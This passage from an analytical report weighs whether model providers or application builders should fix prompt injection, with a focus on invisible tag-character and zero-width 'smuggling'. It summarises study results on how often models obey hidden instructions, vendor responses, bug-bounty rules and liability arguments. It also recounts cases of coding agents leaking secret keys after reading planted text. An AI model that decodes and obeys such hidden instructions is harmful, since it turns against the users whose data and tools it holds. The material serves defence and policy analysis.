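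| Company | Known response | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removes tag characters in the model or API layer | Everyone who builds on its models |
| Anthropic | Claude Code detected and refused them from February 2026 | Users of Claude Code |
| Sourcegraph | Cleans the input in Amp | Users of Amp |
| Amazon | Deals with them in Q Developer, its coding assistant | Users of that product |
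| Windsurf | Said in August 2025 that it was looking into fixes | Unclear |
| Google | Accepted the 2024 report, declined to act on FireTail's, listed known issues in Antigravity | No general protection announced |

As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have announced a fix for tag characters in its models or its API. Rehberger's tests of Gemini 3 are a year old, so later models may behave differently, or Google may have fixed the flaw without announcing it. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that prompt injection in general is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". That is reasonable for instructions in ordinary words, but tag characters are unusually easy to handle because software can recognise every one by its number and delete it without understanding the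 text.

The evidence so far suggests that attackers don't use hidden instructions very much. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft searched customers' email for tag characters to catch prompt injections. After excluding the flag emoji, the team at first found mostly traces left by email-security systems and messages from researchers testing the technique. Then, on 9 February 2026, the number of suspicious messages jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million.

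These messages were fraudulent offers of business loans. The senders had put a tag character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that filters searching for those words would miss them. In the sample Microsoft examined, none of the hidden characters spelled out an instruction to an AI system. The senders used the trick on a large scale until mid-May, but other defences, such as checks on the sender's reputation, caught more than 99 per cent of the messages.

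Rehberger's search of two public collections of skills also found some invisible characters, mostly in emoji, but nothing that looked like a hidden instruction. Neither search rules out a few targeted attacks, which would be easy to miss among millions of emails. Criminals clearly know about tag characters, and the one large campaign on record used them to get past spam filters. Microsoft advises companies to remove the characters before email reaches either a spam filter or an AI model.

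### Why Claude seemed protected in one test and not in another

FireTail's results from autumn 2025 seem to contradict Rehberger's. FireTail found that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude were protected. A month earlier, Rehberger had published a demonstration in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, running in Windsurf, followed hidden instructions. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) later got three other Claude models to follow hidden instructions through Anthropic's API.

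The most likely explanation is that they tested different routes to the model. FireTail compared finished chat products, and a company can clean the text in its own product before the model receives it. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* attributes the good results of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot to this kind of cleaning. Windsurf sends text to Claude by another route, so cleaning in Anthropic's chat product doesn't protect Windsurf. Protection can vary even among one company's products, as Rehberger saw in February 2026 with Claude Code and claude.ai.

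Copilot is a similar case. FireTail found that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot was protected against hidden instructions, but in February 2026 Rehberger got them to work in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with a Claude 4.5 model selected. A test of one product is therefore weak evidence about another with the same name or model.

Part of the difference could also come from the tests themselves, since a chatbot that ignores a hidden instruction may have received it but not understood it. Cyber Security News says only that the three products "appear to scrub" the characters. Graves's results show that a model that can read the characters might easily seem immune.

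### The Reverse CAPTCHA study

An ordinary CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and machines supposedly cannot. Graves reversed the idea and tested whether models would respond to text that people cannot see. The study used 30 trivia questions, each with a hidden instruction to reply with a word other than the correct answer. A model followed the instruction if it gave only that word. The instructions were harmless, so the test measured only whether models would obey hidden text.

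Graves tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their APIs and collected 8,308 answers, including some to questions with no hidden text. Each model was tested with and without a tool for writing and running Python programs. Half of the hidden instructions were in tag characters, and the other half used a code built from two invisible zero-width characters.

The study also varied how much help the model got. In one condition, it got no hint that there was a hidden message. In another, the instructions accompanying the question identified the invisible characters and said they contained a message. In the other two, the instructions explained exactly how to decode the message. In one of these, the hidden message was also worded like a typical attack, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

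| Model | Followed hidden instruction without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because the models used it to decode the text. A model can easily write a short program that converts a string of odd characters into letters, even though it has difficulty recognising the message directly. This matters for coding agents, which can nearly always run programs.

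These averages are not the success rates of a realistic attack, because three of the four conditions included hints. Without hints or the tool, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1 per cent of the time. With the tool but no hints, the rates ranged from 0 to 11 per cent. The highest rates, from 69 to 100 per cent, all came from conditions with hints. Someone who can only send the woman an email cannot put a hint in the builder's instructions, and a hint in the visible part of the email would reveal the attack. Graves therefore treats the results with hints as a measure of what the models can decode, and only the results without hints as a measure of how readily they do it on their own. An attacker who could also write part of the model's instructions, such as a tool's description, might be able to supply the hint.

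These low rates are compatible with Rehberger's demonstrations, which worked without decoding rules of this kind, because a demonstration shows only that an attack can succeed. Rehberger says that models do not always pick up the hidden text, and he found with Amp that the visible words around it affected how reliably the attack worked. Graves used a fixed format, in which the model could answer a simple question instead of following the hidden instruction. The study included no Gemini models, so it does not test Rehberger's judgement that Gemini is especially good at picking up hidden text.

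The attack wording had a lower success rate than the neutral wording for Claude Opus (23.9 per cent, against 32.0) and GPT-5.2 (6.1 per cent, against 11.8), but a higher one for Claude Sonnet (59.6 per cent, against 43.7). The comparison is uneven because the attack wording always came with full decoding rules, while the figures for the neutral wording seem to include the cases without hints. This difference alone could explain the increase for Sonnet. It also makes the decreases for Opus and GPT-5.2 more striking, because the decoding rules should have made the instructions easier to follow.

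### A second invisible code

GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions in tag characters, even with the tool and a full explanation of the code. Graves suggests that OpenAI's tokenizer may handle these characters differently from Anthropic's. A simpler possibility is that OpenAI deletes tag characters before they reach the model, as Rehberger reported in 2025, which would leave GPT-5.2 with nothing to decode.

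The same model followed 69 to 70 per cent of instructions hidden in the zero-width code when it had the tool and a hint. Claude Opus 4 showed the opposite pattern, following 100 per cent of those in tag characters and 48 to 68 per cent of those in the zero-width code under the same conditions. OpenAI's repair seems to have worked for the characters that Goodside used but left another way to hide instructions. CISA's advice to look for other flaws of the same class after each report applies here, although the zero-width code was far less effective without hints.

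Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* describes another code, which can represent any text with only two invisible characters, and mentions one that uses variation selectors, which normally choose between different forms of a symbol. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) reports a January 2026 test of hiding instructions behind an emoji, which worked on Gemini on the first attempt and on Grok on the second, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's AI. DeepSeek had been vulnerable to tag characters a few months earlier, so a model's response to one code does not reliably predict its response to another.

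### What a filter would break

An obvious response is to delete every invisible character before the model reads the text. Deleting tag characters does little harm. The flag of Wales, for example, consists of a plain flag symbol followed by six tag characters, five of which spell an abbreviation for Wales. Deleting them leaves the plain flag. The first version of Microsoft's detector kept raising false alarms over the three flags that use tag characters, until the team made exceptions for them. Rehberger's scanner for skills treats more than ten tag characters in a row as a serious warning. A hidden sentence would normally exceed that limit, but a single flag would not.

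Zero-width characters are harder to remove safely, because ordinary writing needs some of them. In several Indic scripts, a zero-width joiner affects which form of a letter appears, so deleting it can change how a word looks. Many emoji also depend on joiners, and a family emoji may split into a row of individual faces without them. Graves therefore recommends filters that look for the particular patterns used to encode messages and leave other zero-width characters alone. Whoever maintains such a filter has to add a new pattern each time someone invents another code.

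## The case that the model provider must repair the flaw

People who think providers should repair flaws in their models start from the argument that a provider can filter hidden text at the API, where a single change covers every company building on the model. Otherwise, thousands of companies each have to notice every new code for hiding text and add a pattern for it to their own filters. Rehberger made the same point about Google in August 2025, writing on Embrace The Red that the unrepaired flaw "now affects all applications built on top of Gemini".

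Officials have made a similar demand of the whole software industry, called "secure by design". They want manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to deliver products that are safe without special settings. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, which Lai and Spring wrote on behalf of CISA, applies this to AI. Bob Lord, formerly of CISA, compares today's software to cars before seat belts. Carmakers had little reason to put safety first until rules and public expectations changed, as Lewis (2026) recounts in *Why secure-by-design is an incentives problem, with Bob Lord*.

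### Control over the model

A builder can add protections around a hosted model, but only the provider can remove the flaw itself.

Braun, in *Prompt Injections and a demo* (2024), points out that software engineers can often eliminate a whole class of bugs by changing a deeper layer of the technology. In C++, for example, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Braun would rather add checks to the language or its compiler than expect every programmer to be careful every time. Similarly, web developers can stop an attacker's text from running as code by using templates that encode all text automatically. Braun thinks prompt injection also needs a fix at a deeper layer, and that giving the builder's instructions extra weight is not such a fix.

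In both of Braun's examples, though, engineers knew what the deeper repair was. By contrast, security researcher Ariel Fogel told a conference in June 2026 that nobody had yet solved prompt injection at a fundamental level, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). The argument from control is therefore most convincing for flaws with a known central repair, such as tag characters. For other flaws, a provider may still be able to make attacks less likely to succeed. Google DeepMind (2025) says it is crucial to train Gemini to ignore planted instructions, in addition to using defences outside the model.

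Some legal writers want liability to follow control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which whoever controls a layer of an AI system can be liable when that layer fails. A builder would not become responsible for layers it cannot control just because it owns the finished product. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened.

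Lord says companies cannot keep passing security problems on to their customers, but also that a company is responsible for a defect in its product even if the defect came from a supplier. On that view, the provider is responsible for the model, and the builder is still responsible for selling an assistant that contains it.

### One repair or many

Suppose that 1,000 applications use the same hosted model and a researcher reports a flaw in it. If the provider leaves the fix to the builders and 90 per cent of them add a safeguard, that takes 900 separate pieces of work and leaves 100 applications exposed. The next flaw requires another 900. If a random tenth of the builders misses each flaw, about 271 applications will be exposed to at least one of the first three. If the provider instead repairs each flaw at the API, and the repairs work, it does three pieces of work and no application remains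 exposed, even on a pinned version. If a repair stops only some attacks, all 1,000 applications keep part of the risk.

A 2026 dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI systems to tools and data, suggests what happens when builders are left to fix a flaw. The flaw was in the protocol's code, not in a model, but the disagreement was much the same. Researchers at the security company OX Security found that software built on this code could run commands supplied by an attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, the researchers made more than 30 successful disclosures to individual projects, which led to patches for more than ten serious vulnerabilities. The shared code stayed the same, and OX Security called this division of labour a failure that "guarantees vulnerability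 at scale".

Anthropic replied that the behaviour was by design and that developers were responsible for checking what they passed to the code. GitHub's installation withstood the tests, so a developer can use the code safely. But many of the other installations failed, and GitHub has far more security staff than most companies that build on MCP.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* claims that one change to Anthropic's official development kits would instantly protect every project downstream. That seems too optimistic, because projects using an older version of a kit would first have to install the new one. The claim fits a hosted model better, since builders do not need to install anything when the provider changes its API.

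However, it is not always cheaper for the provider to do the work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider sells a model to several competing firms. The provider trains the model on *n* safety examples, which benefits every firm, and each firm can add *k* examples of its own. The firm's model then behaves as if it had been trained on *k* + (*n* + 1)^ρ examples. The exponent ρ discounts the provider's examples because a firm can collect examples that are more relevant to its own task.

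If ρ is 0.5 and the provider uses 9,999 examples, each firm gets the equivalent of 100 examples of its own. Across 1,000 firms, the provider's work replaces 100,000 local examples, about ten times as many as it used. Across ten firms it replaces only 1,000, so the firms could have done the work themselves with fewer examples. The case for central repair therefore gets stronger as more applications share a model, though these numbers are only an illustration. Tsoy's formula assumes that problems become steadily rarer with more training, which fits toxic language or bad advice better than attacks by someone looking for any remaining gap.

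### What builders cannot find out

Application developers would have trouble taking full responsibility for a hosted model even if they wanted to. They cannot inspect its parameters or training data, and they do not see the reports that researchers send to the provider.

In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA and agencies from 16 other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which says that companies using someone else's AI component usually lack the visibility or expertise to deal with its risks. So the component's supplier "should take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further down the supply chain". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all contributed to the document, although that does not commit them to every recommendation.

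Vendors may not tell customers about a flaw even after paying the researcher who reported it. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, used planted text to make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub reveal secret access keys. Anthropic rated the flaw critical and paid Guan $100 in November 2025. GitHub at first dismissed the report as a known issue it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google also paid. But The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* (2026) reports that none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Customers with older versions might never learn that they were exposed, and their security scanners would have no record of the flaw to check for.

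Even a provider that wanted to warn everyone might not know whom to tell. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) notes that companies build models into products without the public's knowledge, and that researchers often report a flaw to one developer when it affects several. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds that companies in AI supply chains often disclose little about whose components they use. A repair at the API protects applications even if the provider doesn't know they exist.

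Builders' lack of information about flaws is a better argument for telling them about the flaws than for repairing them, since a builder who knows of a flaw can at least respond to it. NCSC and CISA ask providers to reduce risks where they can and, where they cannot, to tell customers what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

People harmed by an AI system know even less than builders about what went wrong inside the model, yet someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant was careless. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes letting a jury hear the case without further evidence of carelessness if the model does something closely comparable to a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. An assistant that sends a user's private files to a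 stranger might qualify.

### The least-cost avoider

Economists who study law often recommend placing liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* explains the economics of liability using the old example of sparks from steam trains setting fire to farmers' crops.

Suppose the fires do $10,000 of damage a year. The railway could prevent them by fitting spark guards for $2,000, or the farmers could leave the land beside the track empty and lose $5,000 in crops. The railway is the least-cost avoider, and it will fit the guards if it has to pay for the fires. If the farmers have to bear the losses instead, they will probably leave the land empty, which costs the two sides together $3,000 more than the guards would. The farmers could pool their money and pay the railway to fit the guards, but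 that is hard to organise among many people. If the guards cost $20,000 and the farmers had no cheap precaution either, a liable railway would keep running its trains and pay for the burnt crops. A ban on trains would stop them even if they were worth far more than the crops.

A provider is like the railway when one change by its own staff replaces precautions by thousands of builders. Removing tag characters at the API is a clear example. The builders are like the farmers because they would find it difficult to get together and pay for the repair.

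The principle does not always make the provider responsible. A comment on *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* distinguishes between mistakes and malice. One design change can spare all users the constant care needed to avoid mistakes, but a user can avoid acting maliciously with almost no effort, while a designer has to anticipate an opponent who adapts. This weakens the case for making providers pay when users jailbreak a model for their own ends. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim and cannot prevent the attack so easily, though the provider still faces an opponent who adapts. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* adds that a brokerage firm that breaks securities law with the help of a general-purpose model was probably better placed than the model's developer to prevent the violation.

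Providers might not make the cheapest repair without outside pressure. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider pays for safety training but recovers only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may invest less than is best for the industry as a whole. A minimum safety standard increases the investment, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market. Making the provider liable for accidents has similar results, presumably because the provider and its customers can account for the cost when they negotiate fees.

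Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find a further problem with putting the duty on builders alone. In their model, a weak safety standard for builders can make the final products less safe, because the provider can cut its own spending and rely on builders to make up the difference. In one example with three kinds of application, two became less safe than they were with no regulation. Tsoy's model does not produce this effect, so it may depend on how costs and competition are modelled. Laufer and colleagues get the best results when both the provider and builders have duties. This is consistent with *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which uses the economics of accident law to identify a limit on the least-cost principle: where several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one encourages it to do too little.

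### What the provider does not know

Providers can object that much of the danger comes from decisions they do not make. The list of tools sent with each request may show a provider that an email assistant can send messages, but not whether the assistant asks the user first or how sensitive the user's mailbox is.

Guan's own diagnosis supports this objection. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* quotes Guan as saying the "deeper issue" was that the agents had powerful tools and secret keys in the same place where they processed strangers' text. Google responded by adding instructions to the prompt, and Anthropic by blocking one tool. Guan thinks the agents still have broader access than they need. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects the companies that deploy agents to isolate them and restrict their permissions, though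 it also expects model developers to keep working on prompt injection.

Defenders of central repair can reply that a provider does not need these details to remove a behaviour that hardly any application wants. Deleting tag characters takes the same code whether or not an assistant can send email. This argument supports having the provider fix the flaw, but it does not make the provider responsible for an agent that has credentials it never needed.

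### Changes that break other uses

A central repair also affects customers who rely on the old behaviour. For example, a provider that deleted every zero-width character could break some Indic text and many emoji in every application at once. TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that the companies in the MCP dispute defended their design in these terms, saying they wanted a universal standard that did not limit what developers could run.

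A provider could make the safe behaviour the default and let builders switch it off. OX Security proposed this for MCP, with a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to choose explicitly. NCSC and CISA recommend secure defaults for AI components in general. Such a switch would be easy to offer for an input filter but harder for behaviour the model learned in training, because the provider might have to keep an older version running for customers who depend on it.

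### Open models and the fear of liability

A company that has published a model's parameters cannot recall them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes many possible duties on the original developer as impractical for open models. Even with closed models, the developer cannot foresee every risky modification, and it might respond to a strict duty by forbidding customers to modify its models at all. That would give the largest companies more power over everyone who builds on their models.

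The duty could instead cover only what the provider controls. The provider would have to repair its hosted service, but for a downloadable model it would only have to publish a corrected version and a warning. Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. Under negligence, a developer whose open model is useful to many people would not automatically have to pay for every harm someone does with it.

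In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball raises a broader worry, warning that lawsuits could end the freedom that made software so productive and bring the industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". A reader replied there that companies and their customers can settle responsibility by contract, but an injured bystander has signed nothing. The travel agent would be such a bystander if the email assistant leaked the agent's bank details.

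The strongest objection to the case comes from Ramakrishnan, who supports liability. A developer that may have to pay for the risks it knows about has a reason not to look for them or disclose what it finds. A duty to repair could therefore leave builders with less information than they have now. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before any harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral outside experts checking that developers investigate their models properly.

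## The case that application builders must plan for the flaw

Others argue that providers have no fix for some flaws. They regard the tendency to follow planted instructions as a property of present language models, not a defect that a patch will remove. So they think the builder of an email assistant should treat the model's output as untrusted, as a web developer treats text that a stranger types into a form, and design the product so that a model that follows planted instructions can do little harm.

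### Why prompt injection may have no patch

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's NCSC, made this argument to security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers prevent SQL injection, an attack on databases, by sending commands and users' text separately. David C worries that developers who see prompt injection as the same problem will expect a similar fix and rely on protections that cannot provide it.

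Providers can train a model to prioritize instructions, mark which text is data, or run detectors for planted instructions. But as David C points out, these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. Prompt injection may therefore never be completely fixed.

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. They can usually correct such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises builders to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can reach. One simple rule is to limit the model's powers to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While it reads the travel agent's email, the assistant should be able to do only what the woman would let the travel agent do, which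 would not include searching her mailbox.

David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. Filters that block known phrases do little, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Builders should also distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

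David C argues from how models work that a complete remedy may never come. That leaves room for partial remedies, and in the Gray Swan competition some models resisted planted instructions far better than others. The argument also doesn't cover tag characters, which a filter can delete. Rehberger, whom David C thanks for discussions of the article, has criticised Google for leaving application builders to deal with tag characters. His criticism is compatible with David C's argument, because a provider could easily block some attacks even if the general problem has no remedy.

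OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, gives much the same explanation as David C. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fogel wants companies to go beyond prevention and limit what a hijacked agent can do, for instance with short-lived credentials and automatic stop mechanisms. Fogel also warned that some familiar limits, such as lists of permitted commands, can fail when an agent runs the commands.

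Providers have said similar things about jailbreaks. Microsoft advises its customers to assume that any generative model could be susceptible and to limit the damage a jailbreak could do. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) says that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

Google had a broader version of this idea before it had separate rules for AI. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a useful feature. Google would usually keep such a feature and add protections against large-scale misuse.

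### CSET's forecast

CSET predicted in about early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, that responsibility for dealing with flaws in machine learning would shift from vendors to users. Its main reason was that vendors would often be unable or unwilling to patch their systems, since patches were expensive and incomplete. Like people still running Windows XP after Microsoft stopped supporting it, users would have to make more of the security decisions themselves.

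CSET also expected many systems to adapt to individual users, so a flaw might exist in one customer's copy but not another's. It noted that attacks on machine learning were brittle and had caused less trouble in the real world than in laboratories.

The main reason has held up fairly well for prompt injection. The point about individual copies does not apply well to hosted models, because customers share the same parameters. The comment on brittle attacks is out of date. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that could make Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft gave it a CVE number and patched it on its own servers, so users did not have to fix it themselves.

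CSET recommended that disclosures inform users and their security teams as well as vendors. This has happened much less than the shift in responsibility. For example, no advisory followed Guan's reports.

### What four companies accept as a vulnerability

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The bounty rules show which problems each company treats as security vulnerabilities, but they don't determine which flaws get fixed, since a company can fix a flaw it wouldn't have paid for.

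Google opened a programme for AI flaws in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). In March 2026, OpenAI added a public Safety Bug Bounty to its existing security programme (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a public bounty, and the comparison here uses its rules of 7 May 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers its consumer assistant.

| Company | Jailbreaks and harmful content | Prompt injection | Where excluded reports go |
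|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Excluded | Rewarded if it causes a harmful action or a data leak | The feedback button in the product |
| OpenAI | Excluded from the public safety programme | Accepted if it harms a user and works at least half the time | Private campaigns for some types of harm |
| Anthropic | Excluded from the public programme | Not mentioned | A separate email address; a programme for the most serious jailbreaks |
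| Microsoft | Excluded from the bounty | Accepted if it affects someone other than the attacker | Its reporting portal, under "AI derived harm"; OpenAI, for flaws in OpenAI's models |

The companies give different reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox say that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who attempts it, which makes its impact hard to judge. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and its staff find it hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Their remaining reason, that the supply of jailbreaks may be infinite, is the only one that concerns whether Google can repair the model. Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that jailbreaks do harm, and say Google planned to fund some research on them.

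OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could easily find with a search engine, because it considers their impact too low. Google (2023) used a similar test in its first rules for AI reports, which excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools. Anthropic says its public bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations.

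Anthropic nevertheless pays up to $35,000 for some jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests, if they get past the company's filters and reveal detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI also runs private campaigns on biological risks. Both companies can evidently judge a jailbreak's impact and decide what counts as a new one when they think the danger is great enough. But researchers who join Anthropic's programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot discuss even a resolved jailbreak without permission, so builders may never hear about it.

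For prompt injection, the consequences matter more than the model's behaviour. Microsoft rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions as that user without the user clicking anything. If the user has to click, the rating drops to important. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three related methods of stealing data from Copilot, collectively called ReLeak. If they work without a click, as the headline suggests, they belong in the critical class.

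Google's examples are similar. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions a planted instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays a basic reward of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product.

Anthropic's public rules are more open to interpretation. A planted instruction that hijacks Claude Code could count as a fault in the product's code or as a problem with the model's responses, which the rules exclude. Anthropic accepts reports of commands that get around Claude Code's request for permission, but warns that it will probably close many as duplicates while it works on a broader fix.

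Microsoft assesses reports of harmful content separately, marking each as in or out of scope for investigation without giving it a severity rating. It considers factors such as how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was already available. It does not regard extracting an application's hidden instructions as a vulnerability.

### Changes to the programmes in 2026

OpenAI's new programme accepts some prompt injections even if they do not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that staff may move a submission between the safety and security programmes. A researcher therefore doesn't have to decide whether a flaw is a security vulnerability before reporting it.

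Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme to new reports during the year and directed researchers to the public bounty. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Disclosure Policy* had covered technical flaws in the company's information systems, so the focus on infrastructure and code was not new.

The autumn changes were mostly about the quality of reports. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty because automated submissions had surged and most were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The pause does not apply to Google's AI programme.

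Microsoft (2026) began classing reports as "Complete" or "Not Complete" on 20 October, with higher awards available for complete ones. A complete report needs a reliable demonstration and, "to the extent possible", the root cause. Both are harder to supply for a hosted model, because its answers vary and outsiders cannot inspect its parameters. The qualification should help researchers with the root cause, but Microsoft makes no such allowance for the demonstration.

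### What "not a vulnerability" can mean

When a company says a report does not describe a vulnerability, it may mean that it cannot fix the behaviour, that the behaviour is not severe, or that another team should deal with it.

A provider that cannot fix the behaviour should still tell builders what remains, including how often attacks succeed and under what conditions. The reward rules do little to encourage this. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. At an event for invited researchers in February and March 2026, Microsoft excluded vulnerabilities that it addressed through documentation alone. A researcher who finds a flaw that builders can only plan around therefore has little financial reason to report it, even though the warning could help thousands of builders.

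The claim also needs testing for each flaw. Vendors have good reason not to promise complete protection, since the supply of jailbreaks is endless, but that is a poor reason to leave a particular jailbreak unfixed. According to Kotsovinos and Flynn, Google sends content problems to the feedback button because it records the model version and context that staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google therefore expects that it can improve at least some of this behaviour in the model.

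A flaw's severity depends on the application. Microsoft can reasonably exclude an injection in Copilot that affects only the attacker, but the same behaviour might expose customer files in an agent that another company built on the same model. A provider that dismisses a flaw as minor therefore has to reconsider when its customers connect the model to new tools, or when the model improves, as happened with Gemini and tag characters.

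OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time makes reports easier to check. Brown and Jaycox say Google's staff may be unable to tell whether a report is wrong, they are testing it incorrectly, or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts. If an attack succeeds half the time, the chance that ten independent tests all miss it is about 0.1 per cent.

The threshold makes sense as a rule for paying researchers, but OpenAI would be wrong to treat everything below it as safe. A planted instruction that hijacks an assistant one time in ten would not qualify for OpenAI's programme, yet an attacker who emailed it to 1,000 people with that assistant could expect about 100 successes.

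If the problem belongs to another team, the company has to make sure that team receives the report. This can fail when two companies are involved. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks. If someone finds a jailbreak in Copilot and traces it to the model, neither company's public bounty may cover it, though Microsoft would still accept a report of harmful content through its portal.

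The programmes leave a larger gap for assistants built by other companies. They mainly cover the providers' own products, and none has an obvious category for a planted instruction that hijacks an email assistant an independent builder has made using the API. OpenAI comes closest, since it may consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm if it could take specific steps to fix them. Under that test, a provider is less likely to accept a report about a flaw it can do little to fix.

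### Selling a model for use in agents

Providers add protections around the model in their own products. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks and then added five protections to the Gemini app and Workspace, its office software. Classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions, and extra text reminds the model to stick to the user's task. The software also removes suspicious links, asks the user to confirm some risky actions, and tells the user when it has blocked an attack.

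This is good evidence that application builders have a duty to plan for the flaw. If Google does not trust Gemini to withstand planted instructions on its own, the maker of an email assistant shouldn't either. But an independent builder has fewer protections to work with. The training comes with the model, whereas Google describes the other protections as features of its own products. Google also built its classifiers using a large catalogue of attacks, compiled partly through its bounty programme. A small company could not assemble such a catalogue, though it could add a confirmation step in an afternoon.

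Builders can in turn pass risk to their users. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who switches the mode on. Microsoft likewise excluded vulnerabilities in badly designed agents that its customers had created. Both rules are reasonable when the customer has chosen the dangerous setting and understands it, but less convincing when an agent's main attraction is that nobody has to approve each step.

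A provider that sells a model for use in agents knows the model will read strangers' text and have tools to act with. The provider can fairly leave buyers to decide which tools to connect and when to ask the user, because it cannot see enough of each application to make those choices. It has a much weaker case for leaving buyers to handle attacks it could filter out centrally, or for withholding failure rates it has measured. Buyers who follow David C's advice and ask whether the remaining risk is tolerable need those rates to answer.

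The history of SQL injection also suggests that builders' vigilance will not be enough. According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. They became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better methods and safer defaults. Developers had to adopt the methods themselves, but the defaults came largely from the makers of their tools. AI toolmakers include the model providers, which could ship their agent software with confirmation switched on and access to private data switched off.

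## The case for shared responsibility and a common reporting system

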